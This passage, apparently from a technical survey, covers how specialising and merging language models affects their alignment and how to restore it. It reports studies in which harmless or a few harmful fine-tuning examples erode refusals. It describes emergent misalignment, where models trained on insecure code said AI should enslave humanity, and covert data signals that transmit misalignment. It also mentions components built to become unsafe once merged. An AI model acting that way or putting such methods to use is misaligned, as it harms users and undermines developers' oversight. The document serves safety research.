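| Own model, both | 7.37 | 3.4% | 100% |
| Chinese-LLaMA, fine-tuning | 7.58 | 1.7% | 100% |
| Chinese-LLaMA, chat vector | 7.07 | 0.7% | 20.9% |
| Chinese-LLaMA, half the chat vector | 4.61 | 16.2% | 99.9% |
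| Chinese-LLaMA, fine-tuning and half the chat vector | 7.89 | 0.4% | 100% |

With the team's own model, the chat vector produced better and safer answers than fine-tuning. It also worked better than training Meta's chat model on Chinese and then fine-tuning it, which scored 6.46 with 7.9% unsafe replies. The further training probably erased some of the chat model's abilities.

The safety figures measure unsafe replies rather than refusals, and they would not reveal a model that also refuses harmless requests. They also don't show that refusals work in Chinese. Chinese-LLaMA with the full chat vector answered about four-fifths of the safety prompts in a language other than Chinese, mostly English, so its low unsafe rate depends largely on those replies. Halving the chat vector fixed the language problem but lost much of the safety and the ability to follow instructions. The model kept both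 only when it had already been fine-tuned in Chinese. A user who adds a chat vector should therefore check the language of the replies and expect to need some examples in the target language.

Tests on newer models are less favourable. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) reports further pretraining Qwen3 models on Cantonese and Hong Kong text, then adding chat vectors. On a Cantonese benchmark, the 8B model scored 3.18% above Alibaba's official version, but the 30B model scored 2.55% below it, with most of the loss in an English knowledge test. The official Qwen3 models are harder to beat than a 2023 model that its developers had just fine-tuned. *Enhancing Japanese Large Language Models with Reasoning Vectors* (2025) uses the same subtraction to transfer the effects of reasoning training to Japanese models, with a coefficient to control the strength of the transfer.

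### A language module and a task module

The chat vector changes every weight. Liu and Niehues (2025), in *Middle-Layer Representation Alignment for Cross-Lingual Transfer in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, instead trained two small adapters for Llama 3 8B-Instruct and merged them. One learned a task, and the other learned to represent a sentence and its translation in similar ways. For a sentence s and its translation t, the second adapter's training minimises

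loss = −log( exp(sim(s, t)) / Σ exp(sim(s, v)) )

where sim is the cosine similarity of the model's activations in its middle layer, and the sum covers the sentences v in the same training batch. The loss is low when s is closer to its translation than to the other sentences. A few hundred translated pairs per language were enough.

The task was to pick out details, such as a time or a place, from requests to a voice assistant. The task adapter was trained on examples in five languages and tested on fifteen others, including Welsh and Swahili. Alone, it scored 60.2. A weighted average of the two adapters scored 61.3, and a single adapter trained for both purposes scored 61.7. In a similar test on machine translation from English into three languages that had no task data, the scores were 79.6, 80.2 and 80.7. Merging therefore kept between half and three-quarters of the gain from joint training,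 and it doesn't require the original task data.

The gains are small, however. With joint training, the five languages in the translated pairs gained 3.8 points on the voice-assistant task, while the other ten gained only 0.4. Languages that the model already handled well also gained little, so Portuguese would probably benefit less than Welsh. The team trained both adapters with the same settings and tuned the average on development data, and someone using adapters from the Hub may not be able to do either.

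### Why a new base model breaks an adapter

Adapters run into the same problem as averages of separately trained networks: the same numbers inside two models can stand for different things. Suppose a layer receives two numbers. In model A, the first measures how medical the text is and the second how Portuguese it is, while in model B the order is reversed. An adapter for A raises the layer's first output on medical text:

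τ_A = [0.6, 0; 0, 0]

Here a semicolon separates the rows, and each column belongs to one input number. Adding this matrix to B raises the same output on Portuguese text instead.

Real models differ by more than the order of their numbers. *Bilinear Coordinate Alignment for Training-Free Task-Vector Transfer* (Son, Jung and colleagues, 2026) compared two image models with the same design but different pretraining data. Both grouped similar inputs together, yet their raw activations had almost nothing in common because the models expressed similar relationships in different coordinates.

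A new release may also be a further-trained version of the old base. Many of the coordinates then stay the same, which is why a chat vector can work after continued pretraining. However, an adapter made for Llama 3 did badly on Llama 3.1. If the new model has wider layers, the old matrices don't fit.

### Transporting a task vector step by step

Son and colleagues' method, BiCo, starts from how training creates a task vector. For a layer with input x and output y = xθᵀ, one step of gradient descent changes the weights θ by −ηgᵀx, where η is the step size and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to y. Over the whole of training,

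τ = −Σ ηₜ gₜᵀxₜ

Each term pairs an input pattern with an output pattern, so moving the task vector means converting both to the new model's coordinates. For each layer, the procedure is:

1. Run a small set of labelled examples through both base models. Record the layer's inputs, X_A and X_B, and the gradients at its outputs, G_A and G_B.
2. Find the matrix R_in that brings X_A R_in as close as possible to X_B without changing lengths or angles. The solution comes from the singular value decomposition X_AᵀX_B = UΣVᵀ, which gives R_in = UVᵀ.
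3. Find R_out from G_A and G_B in the same way.
4. Convert the task vector and add it to model B's weights:

τ_B = R_outᵀ τ_A R_in

In the two-number example, the outputs already match, so R_out changes nothing. R_in swaps the columns, giving [0, 0.6; 0, 0], and model B now responds to medical text. If the models have different numbers of layers, BiCo matches each target layer to the source layer at about the same relative depth.

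Son and colleagues tested this mainly on image classifiers, using eight datasets that included satellite photographs and road signs. The table shows transfer between the two models with the same design. The last column gives each method's gain as a share of the gain from fine-tuning model B directly.

| Method | Average accuracy | Gain recovered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model B unchanged | 62.2 | 0% |
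| Task vector added unchanged | 54.2 | −26% |
| TransFusion | 63.7 | 5% |
| THESEUS | 68.9 | 22% |
| GradFix | 70.8 | 28% |
| BiCo | 80.0 | 58% |
| Model B fine-tuned directly | 92.9 | 100% |

TransFusion is a re-basin method, which reorders one model's hidden units to match the other's. It would solve the two-number example, but not a case where model B spreads "medical" over both numbers. GradFix, or gradient-sign masking, keeps only the task vector entries that would reduce model B's loss, according to the sign of the loss gradient. It would delete a misplaced 0.6 but could not move it to the right column. THESEUS matches the activations entering and leaving each layer, without using gradients.

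TransFusion used no labelled examples here, while the last three transfer methods used five per category. The gradients account for much of BiCo's advantage. In a separate test with 100 examples per dataset, converting only the inputs scored 61.2, only the outputs 70.5, and both 79.7.

BiCo recovered 54% of the gain when the new model had wider layers. When the new model was both wider and deeper, BiCo recovered 53% based on the reported averages, but the reported starting accuracy of 70.3 doesn't match the 73.0 average of the eight underlying scores. With 73.0 as the starting accuracy, BiCo recovered 47% of the gain.

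BiCo's only language test moved task vectors from T5-3B to the smaller T5-Large, for tasks such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The researchers trained a simple classifier on top of the model, on the same examples used for the transfer. BiCo raised average accuracy from 54.7 to 67.0 with 50 examples, and from 71.1 to 76.1 with 200. Fine-tuning T5-Large on all the data gave 86.8. No experiment involved a model that writes answers or refuses requests, so it is unknown whether BiCo can move a chat model's abilities or its alignment.

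### When to retrain

A developer who still has the original training data should normally retrain on the new base. Direct fine-tuning beat BiCo on every image dataset, and even in the easiest setting the average gap was about 13 points. T-Tech, which keeps its training data, has little reason to transport its experts instead of retraining them.

Retraining can also be the better choice when the original data is unavailable. BiCo needs labelled examples to calculate its gradients, and at five per category, one of the image datasets, which has 397 categories, requires 1,985 labelled images. Son and colleagues did not compare BiCo with fine-tuning on just those images. In the language test, BiCo's advantage over the unchanged model shrank from 12.3 points with 50 examples to 5.0 with 200. Liu and colleagues' target-task adapters worked well with a hundred examples per task, so training a new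 adapter is at least worth trying for a user with that many.

Someone who needs only the old skill may not have to move it. In the test with wider layers, the original specialist scored 92.9 on its old base, while the transported version scored 76.5 on the new one. Transport makes more sense when the training data is gone, labelled examples are scarce and the user needs the skill in the new model, alongside its other abilities. Proxy-tuning is another option if the old and new models share a vocabulary.

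## What happens to alignment when models are specialised and combined

Most of the tests described so far measured whether a reused model can do a task. A specialist or merged model can pass all of them and still answer requests that its base model would have refused. Researchers usually measure this with the harmful-response rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model answers instead of refusing. Another language model normally judges which replies are unsafe. Many papers call this rate the attack success rate, even when the test uses plain requests that aren't designed to get around refusals.

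### Where refusals come from

Suppose the clinic downloads a medical adapter. If the adapter's maker trained it on an aligned chat model, the combined weights are

θ = θ_raw + τ_align + τ_medical

where θ_raw is the raw pretrained model and τ_align is everything that instruction tuning and alignment training changed. Adding the adapter leaves τ_align in place, and deleting the adapter brings back the original chat model. But each layer responds to the sum, so τ_medical can interfere with refusals without removing anything.

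If the maker trained the adapter on the raw model instead, there is no τ_align, and the combined model refuses harmful requests only if the adapter's training taught it to. *You Snooze, You Lose* (Arazzi, Kembu and colleagues, 2026) studied this case with seven raw models and adapters for eight professional domains. With adapters trained only on domain data, the models answered 69.8% of harmful requests. With safety examples mixed into the training data, they answered 1.4%. The raw models did not refuse in the first place, so the high rate is not evidence that the domain adapters damaged anything. It is therefore worth checking whether an adapter was trained on the raw or the instruction-tuned version of a model, since their names often differ by a single word.

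A model's alignment seems to depend on a small part of its weights. *Alignment-Preserving Large Language Model Merging via Fisher-Guided Geometric Constraints* (Roy, Patel and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier findings that safety training makes a small but structured change to the weights. This change barely affects a layer's output on ordinary requests, but pushes it towards a refusal on harmful ones.

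Roy and colleagues illustrate what this means for later training using a model with two directions of change, one of them important for alignment. They measure the disturbance as 9a² + b², where a is movement along the important direction and b is movement along the other. A specialist that moves 0.1 along the important direction and 0.5 along the other has a disturbance of 0.34. One that moves 0.5 and 0.1 travels the same distance but has a disturbance of 2.26. The size of a task vector is therefore a poor guide to how much it will disturb alignment.

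### Harmless fine-tuning weakens refusals

*Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-tuning* (Henderson, Qi and colleagues, 2024) summarises experiments that the team published in 2023. The team fine-tuned two aligned models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama 2 7B Chat, on popular public datasets. Alpaca and Dolly contain general instructions with answers, and LLaVA-Instruct contains conversations about images. The table gives the percentage of responses that were harmful before and after one pass through each dataset.

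| Model | Training data | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5 | 31.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5 | 23.9 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Alpaca | 0.3 | 16.1 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Dolly | 0.6 | 12.1 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0.0 | 18.8 |

The starting rates for one model differ because each dataset has its own system prompt, the standing instructions placed before a user's message. The team used the same system prompt before and after training, so the prompt can't explain the increases.

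Fine-tuning on ten openly harmful examples raised GPT-3.5's rate of harmful responses from 1.8% to 88.8%, far more than harmless data did. But the results with harmless data matter more for reuse, since most people who publish specialised models aren't trying to remove refusals. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally made the damage worse, so two adapters trained on the same data can differ in safety. Requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning got through more often than others, so a short test that left these out would have missed much of the problem.

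Later studies found the same effect in newer models. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) cites examples with Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct and Mistral 7B-Instruct, both fine-tuned on Alpaca. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that adapters trained on GSM8K (a set of school mathematics problems) substantially weakened safety in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct, though less than harmful data did. Mathematics adapters are common in the pools described earlier, and nothing about them would suggest to a user that they affect refusals.

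The largest increase in harmful responses after fine-tuning on harmless data comes from models that take audio as input. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports that the rate rose from single digits to as high as 87.12%. That is the highest figure from three models and four datasets, and the researchers selected harmless recordings for their closeness to harmful ones, so typical fine-tuning would probably have a smaller effect.

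### Why refusals are fragile

*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) reviews several proposed explanations. One is that alignment training mainly affects the first few tokens of a reply. A model that begins with "I can't help" usually goes on to refuse, and one that begins with "Step 1" usually goes on to answer. The replies in a set of mathematics problems all begin with a solution, so training on them could make a model less likely to open with a refusal, even though none of the examples is about safety.

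Another explanation is that alignment depends on a sparse set of weights, which later training can change by accident. Further training may also pull the model back towards its pretrained behaviour, because pretraining uses far more data than alignment does. Other studies find that the damage depends on the content of the fine-tuning data and on how similar it is to the alignment data. More than one of these explanations could apply to the same model.

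In the experiments with audio models, the fine-tuned models still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones internally but no longer refused the harmful ones. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) similarly argues that harmless fine-tuning of text models disrupts the route from recognising a harmful request to refusing it. This would explain both why alignment is easy to lose and why developers can often recover it, since the model wouldn't have to relearn what is harmful.

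### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning can accidentally change behaviours other than refusals. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues described models that became hostile or deceptive on subjects unrelated to their training. They fine-tuned GPT-4o to respond to coding requests with programs that contained security flaws, without telling the user about the flaws, and then asked it questions unrelated to programming.

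The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, according to Nature Asia's *人工知能:整合性のとれていない大規模言語モデルはタスク間で悪影響を広げる可能性がある* (2026), a summary of the later journal version. It also gave misaligned answers to a set of unrelated questions about 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original GPT-4o. Some answers said AI should enslave humanity, and others gave harmful or violent advice. The team selected the questions, so the 20% figure isn't an estimate of how often the model would misbehave in ordinary use.

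The team trained three other groups of models to find out what caused this:

- Models trained on secure code did not become misaligned, so training on code was not the cause.
- Models trained on insecure code that the user had requested for a lesson on security did not become misaligned either. The flaws alone were therefore not enough, and the apparent purpose of the answer mattered.
- Models trained to comply with harmful requests, which the team calls jailbroken, also gave no misaligned answers to these questions. Losing refusals and becoming broadly misaligned are therefore different failures, and a test for one can miss the other.

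These comparisons use ten training runs for the insecure models and six for each of the other groups, so a single odd run is unlikely to have produced the result. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. *Nature* published the work in January 2026 as *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues).

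*Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) lists many reproductions of the effect. Researchers got similar results by training on bad medical advice and on answers that exploit flaws in a scoring system, and they also found the effect in reasoning models. The best-supported explanation is that a model contains features that correspond to personas, or kinds of character. Training on carelessly harmful code strengthens a persona that would write such code, and this persona also shapes the model's answers to the other questions. When researchers changed these features in experiments, the behaviour changed too. Another study found that models learn a broad change of persona more easily than a change confined to one subject.

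The same review describes the criticism that training only on narrow data poorly represents how companies train whole models, so experiments should mix in ordinary data. This criticism applies less to reuse, because people who publish an adapter for one task may well have trained it on a single narrow dataset, much as Betley and colleagues did.

For the clinic, the reproduction with bad medical advice is most relevant. If the maker of a medical adapter trained it on careless answers from a forum, the adapter might give poor medical advice and be misaligned in other ways too. Reading the training data, where the maker has published it, would not rule this out. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code, had it write number sequences, and removed every sequence containing a number with bad associations, such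 as 666 or 911. Training on the remaining sequences could still make a model misaligned.

### How averaging dilutes alignment

Merging can weaken alignment even if no component has learned anything harmful. Suppose the clinic averages an aligned chat model with a medical model that someone trained from the same raw model without any alignment. The result is

θ = θ_raw + ½τ_align + ½τ_medical

The average contains only half of the alignment change. With one aligned model among five, it would contain a fifth.

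Behaviour need not fall by the same proportion. Suppose a reply can begin with either a refusal or an answer, and let d be the model's score for the refusal minus its score for the answer. The softmax function gives the refusal a probability of σ(d), where σ again maps d to a value between 0 and 1. If d is −4 for the raw model on a harmful request, it refuses 2% of the time. The table shows what happens with three strengths of alignment training if d changes in proportion to the weights, which is only roughly true of real networks.

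| Change in d from alignment | Refusals with the full change | Refusals with half of it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| +5 | 73% | 18% |
| +8 | 98% | 50% |
| +16 | almost 100% | 98% |

The same halving removes three-quarters of the refusals in the first row and almost none in the last. The effect depends on the margin by which the aligned model favoured refusal. Testing the aligned model alone may not reveal this margin, since the models in the last two rows both look almost perfect before the merge.

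In the chat vector experiments, halving the vector made Chinese-LLaMA's replies much less safe, although part of the change probably came from the model switching from English back to Chinese.

The result is different when every component comes from the same aligned model. Each then contains τ_align in full, and so does their average:

θ = θ_raw + τ_align + ½(τ₁ + τ₂)

Here averaging halves the disturbance from each specialist rather than the alignment, so the merged model might even refuse more reliably than either specialist. Naive merging lacks this benefit because it keeps both disturbances at full strength.

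### Tests of merged models

In *Model Merging and Safety Alignment: One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch* (2024), Hammoud and colleagues found that popular merging methods pass on misalignment along with expertise. As Roy and colleagues summarise the study, one misaligned component can dominate the safety of the merged model while its task scores hardly change, so checking only those scores would miss the problem.

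Roy and colleagues also write, mistakenly, that the components in the study by Hammoud's team were individually safe. Some were already poorly aligned, so the study shows that misalignment can spread through a merge, not that well-aligned components commonly combine into an unsafe model.

A later experiment with aligned components had a better outcome. *A Single Suffix to Break Them All* (2026) merged every possible pair of five task-specific models descended from aligned Llama 2 models. On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, the ten merged models had an average harmful-response rate close to zero, as the arithmetic predicts when all the components share an aligned base. The Llama 2 models had answered none of the requests themselves, so their refusals may also have been strong enough to withstand considerable weakening. The average could hide one merge with a higher rate, but it limits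 how high that rate could be. For example, if the average were 1%, no single merge could be above 10%.

The requests in that test were direct. *When Skills Meet Safety* (2026) argues that counting refusals of fixed requests is the wrong way to measure safety in merged models, because people who want a harmful answer will reword a request that fails. In the last row of the table above, halving the alignment change lowers d from 12 to 4, yet the refusal rate falls only from almost 100% to 98%. Much less persuasion would then change the model's answer, but the refusal rate on fixed requests would barely change.

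Merging can also make a specialist safer. In *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs*, Thakkar, Fournier and colleagues blended the weight changes from domain training with those from alignment training, and the resulting specialists were safer and about as useful. Whether merging strengthens or weakens alignment depends on the starting model, because the same merged model has a larger share of alignment in its weights than the unaligned specialist but a smaller share than the aligned model.

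### Blending an aligned model with its raw version

Some people dilute alignment on purpose because alignment training has drawbacks. One is that it worsens calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. When a well-calibrated model gives answers with 80% confidence, about 80% of them are right. The expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence, weighted by group size. A model that is 90% sure of every answer and right 40% of the time has an error of 0.5.

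*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (Hu, Minixhofer and Collier, 2025) measured calibration error, the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, for seven sizes of Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5. On MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test of knowledge, the error was 0.02 to 0.07 before instruction tuning and 0.33 to 0.66 after. On a test of graduate-level science, instruction tuning raised average confidence from around 40% to over 90%, with little change in accuracy.

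The team then blended each instruction-tuned model with its raw version, without further training. A coefficient λ of 0 gives the raw model and 1 gives the instruction-tuned one. The main experiments blended the two along an arc, but a straight line gave similar results. The table shows results for Gemma 3 12B, with IFEval again measuring instruction following. Higher ToxiGen scores are safer, while higher WMDP scores mean more hazardous knowledge.

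| λ | MMLU-Pro accuracy | Calibration error | IFEval | ToxiGen | WMDP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (raw) | 42.4 | 0.024 | 19.4 | 43.2 | 56.2 |
| 0.3 | 44.1 | 0.173 | 35.5 | 43.2 | 57.8 |
| 0.5 | 44.1 | 0.265 | 47.5 | 43.3 | 58.8 |
| 0.7 | 43.2 | 0.352 | 55.5 | 54.6 | 58.5 |
| 0.9 | 41.4 | 0.430 | 76.2 | 58.2 | 58.3 |
| 1 (instruction-tuned) | 39.8 | 0.533 | 77.1 | 86.4 | 56.4 |

The half-and-half blend was more accurate than either parent and had half the calibration error of the instruction-tuned model. It also kept about half of the improvement in following instructions, but it was no better than the raw model on ToxiGen. Even the blend with 90% of the instruction-tuned model lost 28 points on ToxiGen, about two-thirds of what instruction tuning had gained. Its IFEval score fell by less than one point, so a user who tested only instruction following would have missed the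 loss.

The pattern was similar for Qwen2.5 7B. The instruction-tuned version scored 82.8 on ToxiGen, the raw one scored 60.3, and all nine blends scored between 57.8 and 59.3. Hu and colleagues state that no blend is less safe than the raw model, which they call the "safety floor", but all nine Qwen blends scored 1.0 to 2.5 points below it. The differences are small, but they contradict the claim. The comparison with the raw model also matters little to someone who was using the aligned model before.

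Hu and colleagues describe ToxiGen as a test of generated toxicity, but the standard version in the program they used has the model judge whether a given statement is hateful. The raw Gemma model and several of the blends scored exactly 43.2, which would happen if they gave the same answer to every question. The steep drop may therefore mean that the blends became worse at judging whether statements are hateful, rather than that they wrote more hateful statements.

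WMDP measures what a model knows about dangerous subjects, not whether it would help someone use that knowledge. Its scores stayed within about three points for Gemma and four for Qwen. None of these tests measured refusals, so the study doesn't show how often a blend would answer a harmful request. Hu and colleagues advise thorough safety testing before anyone uses a blend.

Raising λ above 1, which goes past the aligned model, doesn't improve alignment either. The IFEval score fell from 75.4 at λ = 1.1 to 10.3 at λ = 2.

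### Properties that change separately

People use "alignment" to mean several properties, and a test usually covers only one of them. The experiments above show that one property can improve while another gets worse.

| Property | What a test measures | What a good score leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refusal | How many harmful requests the model declines | It may decline harmless requests too |
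| Over-refusal | How many harmless requests the model declines | It may accept harmful ones |
| Toxicity | Whether the model writes or recognises hateful text | It may give polite instructions for fraud |
| Honesty | Whether the model avoids false or deceptive statements | It may truthfully explain something dangerous |
| Calibration | Whether confidence matches accuracy | It may be wrong most of the time |
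| Instruction following | Whether the model does exactly what it is told | It may do so when the request is harmful |

Refusal and over-refusal need to be tested together, because a model that declines everything has a harmful-response rate of zero. The clinic's patients might ask how many painkillers are dangerous, or how someone could have used their insurance number without permission. A merged model that refuses both questions is of little use to the clinic, but still counts as safe if only harmful responses are measured. The studies of harmless fine-tuning and merging described above mostly report only harmful-response rates.

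The Alignment Quality Index, which Borah and colleagues proposed in 2025 and Roy and colleagues use in their merging method, measures alignment by how cleanly a model's activations separate safe prompts from unsafe ones. According to Roy and colleagues, Borah's team found that this separation can shrink while refusal rates still look stable, which would make the index a useful early warning. But the audio models could still distinguish harmful requests from safe ones after they had stopped refusing them, so a measure of separation alone could have given them a good score.

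### Testing the combined model

Two components can each pass a safety test and still make an unsafe model when combined. Suppose an aligned model has a refusal score d of 8 on some harmful request, and each of two adapters lowers it by 5. With either adapter alone, d is 3 and the model refuses 95% of the time. If the user adds both at full strength, d is −2 and the model refuses 12% of the time. If the user averages them instead, d is 3. Because the outcome also depends on the merging method and coefficients, testing the components alone can't show whether the merged model will be safe. *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026) shows that someone can also deliberately create components that behave safely alone but produce an unsafe model once merged.

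A user can test a merged model like any other model, but the test has to use the final coefficients and the system prompt the model will run with, since each can change the result. For the clinic, the test should also include requests in Portuguese, because refusals learned in English may not carry over. It also needs enough requests, because a model that answers none of 100 harmful requests could still answer up to about 3% of similar ones.

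Routing is harder to test because a router that chooses three of 48 adapters has 17,296 possible sets and may weight the adapters differently for each query. Nobody can test every combination, so the user has to send harmful requests through the whole system and see which adapters it chooses. A request for a dangerous drug combination would probably go to the medical adapter, and if that adapter has weakened refusals, the safety of the others won't help. The tests of LoraRetriever, Arrow and LORAUTER described earlier measured task scores, so they would not have revealed this problem.

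Combining models during generation can also weaken alignment. Suppose an aligned model gives a refusal a probability of 0.9 and an unaligned specialist gives it 0.05. Averaging the probabilities gives 0.475, and multiplying and rescaling them gives 0.32. If the system then starts to answer, both models have to continue from that text. An aligned model whose alignment mostly affects the first few tokens may continue the answer instead of refusing.

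Henderson and colleagues recommended in 2024 that companies warn customers that a model's safeguards may not survive fine-tuning. They gave the example of someone who customises a model for a school app without realising this has weakened its safety. A person who downloads an already specialised model is in a worse position, because they may not know how its maker trained it or whether anyone tested its refusals afterwards.

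## Ways to keep or restore alignment in a reused model

A developer who trains a specialist model can help it keep refusing harmful requests by adding safety examples to the training data. *SafeMERGE* (Djuhera, Kadhe et al., 2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct on the mathematics problems in GSM8K, and the model's rate of harmful responses rose from 11.3% to 28.3%. With safety examples added, the rate rose only to 12.5%, and accuracy on the problems was 77.4%, compared with 78.2% without them.

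Someone who downloads a finished specialised model can't do this, because the training is over and the data is usually missing. They can still intervene during a merge, edit the specialised model's weights afterwards, or correct the model while it generates text.

### Merging only the layers that deviate

SafeMERGE, the method that Djuhera's team proposes, repairs an adapter that someone trained on an aligned model. It needs the raw and aligned versions of the base model, plus a "safe" adapter trained on harmful requests with safe replies. The team trained several safe adapters on 100 to 2,500 public examples and kept the one that gave the fewest harmful responses. The same safe adapter can repair every specialist made from that base. For each layer, the steps are:

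1. Subtract the raw weights from the aligned weights. The difference, V, is what alignment training changed.
2. Measure how much the specialist's update, ΔW, overlaps with the directions that V uses.
3. If the overlap is below a threshold τ, replace the update with αΔW + (1 − α)ΔW_safe, a blend with the safe adapter's update for that layer. Otherwise, leave it alone.

The overlap is

ρ = cos(ΔW, VVᵀΔW)

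where cos is the cosine similarity. Multiplying by VVᵀ keeps the output directions that alignment training changed strongly and shrinks the rest. Suppose a layer has two outputs, and alignment training changed only the first. An update of (3, 1) becomes (3, 0), so ρ is 0.95. An update of (1, 3) becomes (1, 0), so ρ is 0.32. With τ at 0.7, SafeMERGE would keep (3, 1) and blend (1, 3) with the safe update.

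The table shows results for adapters trained on GSM8K. The harmful-response rates were measured on DirectHarm, a set of harmful requests, with Meta's Llama Guard model as the judge. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, fine-tuned | Accuracy, SafeMERGE | Harmful, original | Harmful, fine-tuned | Harmful, SafeMERGE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 22.7 | 27.4 | 27.0 | 5.0 | 27.8 | 7.5 |
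| Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct | 73.8 | 78.2 | 78.5 | 11.3 | 28.3 | 8.8 |
| Qwen2 7B-Instruct | 58.4 | 70.1 | 72.9 | 18.2 | 25.3 | 8.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B-Instruct | 54.6 | 77.0 | 78.4 | 14.2 | 22.1 | 10.1 |

SafeMERGE removed most of the harmful responses with almost no loss of accuracy. With adapters trained on PubMedQA, a set of questions about biomedical research, the harmful-response rate fell by 4 to 18 points and accuracy changed by less than one point. The small gains in accuracy may come from the same regularising effect that merging with random adapters seemed to have.

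Three of the four models repaired with SafeMERGE answered fewer harmful requests than the aligned models they came from, so the method does more than restore lost refusals. It also adds safety training through the safe adapter.

The overlap test gives an update and its exact opposite the same score. In the example, (−3, −1) becomes (−3, 0), and ρ is again 0.95. A layer whose update reversed alignment training could therefore pass as safe. Djuhera and colleagues write that the test catches updates perpendicular or opposed to the safety direction, but ρ is never negative, so the test can't identify the opposed ones.

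The safe adapter may matter more than the choice of layers. To support their choice, the team compared it with selecting layers by distance, which left Llama 3.1 with an accuracy of 42.1% and a harmful-response rate of 17.4%. But this accuracy is more than 30 points below the unmodified model's, which suggests that something else went wrong in that run. Blending the same number of randomly chosen layers would be a better control.

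### Limiting movement that affects alignment

AlignMerge, from Roy and colleagues, builds alignment into the merge. It starts from an aligned base model and combines a safety-trained model with one or more specialist models.

AlignMerge uses Fisher information, which measures how sensitive a model is to small changes in its weights. To estimate it, the method runs safety prompts with suitable replies through the aligned base model and calculates the gradient of the loss for each one. If the gradients are consistently large along some direction, a small change to the weights in that direction will noticeably change how the model handles such prompts. AlignMerge treats the most sensitive directions as the ones that matter for alignment.

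It then looks for the merged weights that minimise the sum of three penalties:

- The distance from the models in the merge, so that the result keeps their skills.
- Movement away from the aligned base along the sensitive directions.
- Any shortfall below a minimum alignment score, such as 95% of the base's score.

Suppose the specialists' average update is 0.5 along a sensitive direction and 0.5 along a neutral one. If the merged model's update in a given direction is x, the distance penalty is (x − 0.5)² in each direction, and the alignment penalty adds 4x² in the sensitive one. The total penalty is lowest at 0.1 in the sensitive direction and 0.5 in the neutral one, so the merge keeps a fifth of the sensitive change and all of the neutral one.

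With Llama 3 8B, the best specialist produced toxic text 24.1% of the time, a plain average of the models 22.7%, AlignMerge 8.3% and the safety-trained model 6.1%. Removing the penalty on sensitive directions raised AlignMerge's rate to 14.7%, and removing the minimum score raised it to 13.9%, so both seem to help. AlignMerge scored 79.6 on reasoning, compared with 80.3 for the best specialist.

In Roy and colleagues' results for Llama 3, the merged model scores 0.7 to 1.1 points below the best specialist on following instructions, reasoning and helpfulness, although they claim that it matches or exceeds the specialist on all three. The loss is small and the reduction in toxicity is large. Part of the reported alignment gain is circular, because the alignment score in the third penalty is the Alignment Quality Index, which the team also uses to evaluate the result. The toxicity figures are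 more independent, but they don't show whether the merged model refuses harmful requests.

The team also reports that AlignMerge beats SafeMERGE, which had a toxicity rate of 11.8%. But the version they describe compares each update directly with the safe model's update and swaps whole layers, whereas the original uses each update's overlap with V and blends the layers. The comparison may therefore underrate the original.

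### Keeping important neurons separate

Including an aligned model in a merge does little good if another model overwrites the weights behind its refusals. *LED-Merging* (2025) tries to prevent this by using gradients to locate the neurons (hidden units) that matter most to each model and selecting which ones to protect. It then keeps the models' sets of neurons disjoint, so that two models don't change the same neuron.

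In *LED-Merging*'s tests on Llama 3 8B, a code specialist answered 61.25% of the harmful requests in the HarmBench benchmark, an aligned model answered 21.5%, and the merge of the two answered 14.75%. A merge with a mathematics specialist scored 52.4% on the GSM8K maths problems, compared with 79.0% for the specialist alone. The paper presents this as preserving performance, but the merged model lost about a third of the specialist's accuracy. Two other merging methods, TIES and task arithmetic, scored 53.0% and 13.1% on the same problems.

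### Mixing training data or merging models

A team that has the training data can either train one model on all of it or train separate models and merge them. *Mix Data or Merge Models?* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) compared these options for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness.

They collected ten public preference datasets and sorted them into five groups by what the comparisons reward, such as honesty alone or helpfulness and harmlessness together. To test merging, they trained one model per group with DPO, then merged the five using each of a dozen methods, plus one of their own. To test mixing, they trained one model on data from all the groups, choosing the mixture by rules of thumb, by a reward model's scores, or by a measure of how much the datasets conflict. They ran both tests with Llama 3 8B-Instruct and Mistral 7B-Instruct.

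The merging method RESM extends TSV-Merge. In each layer, it gives more weight to models that have more unusually large changes, and the number of pieces it keeps varies by layer. The table compares RESM with the best data mixture. Helpfulness is an average over eight tests, including mathematics and programming. HaluEval-Wild measures honesty by how well a model avoids made-up answers, SaladBench measures safety, and OR-Bench measures whether a model avoids refusing harmless requests. Higher scores are better on every measure.

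| Measure | Llama, original | Llama, mixed data | Llama, merged | Mistral, original | Mistral, mixed data | Mistral, merged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Helpfulness | 58.8 | 60.4 | 59.6 | 41.7 | 42.5 | 43.2 |
| HaluEval-Wild | 53.5 | 55.6 | 58.2 | 62.2 | 62.1 | 61.5 |
| SaladBench | 91.2 | 92.1 | 89.9 | 78.1 | 81.9 | 84.3 |
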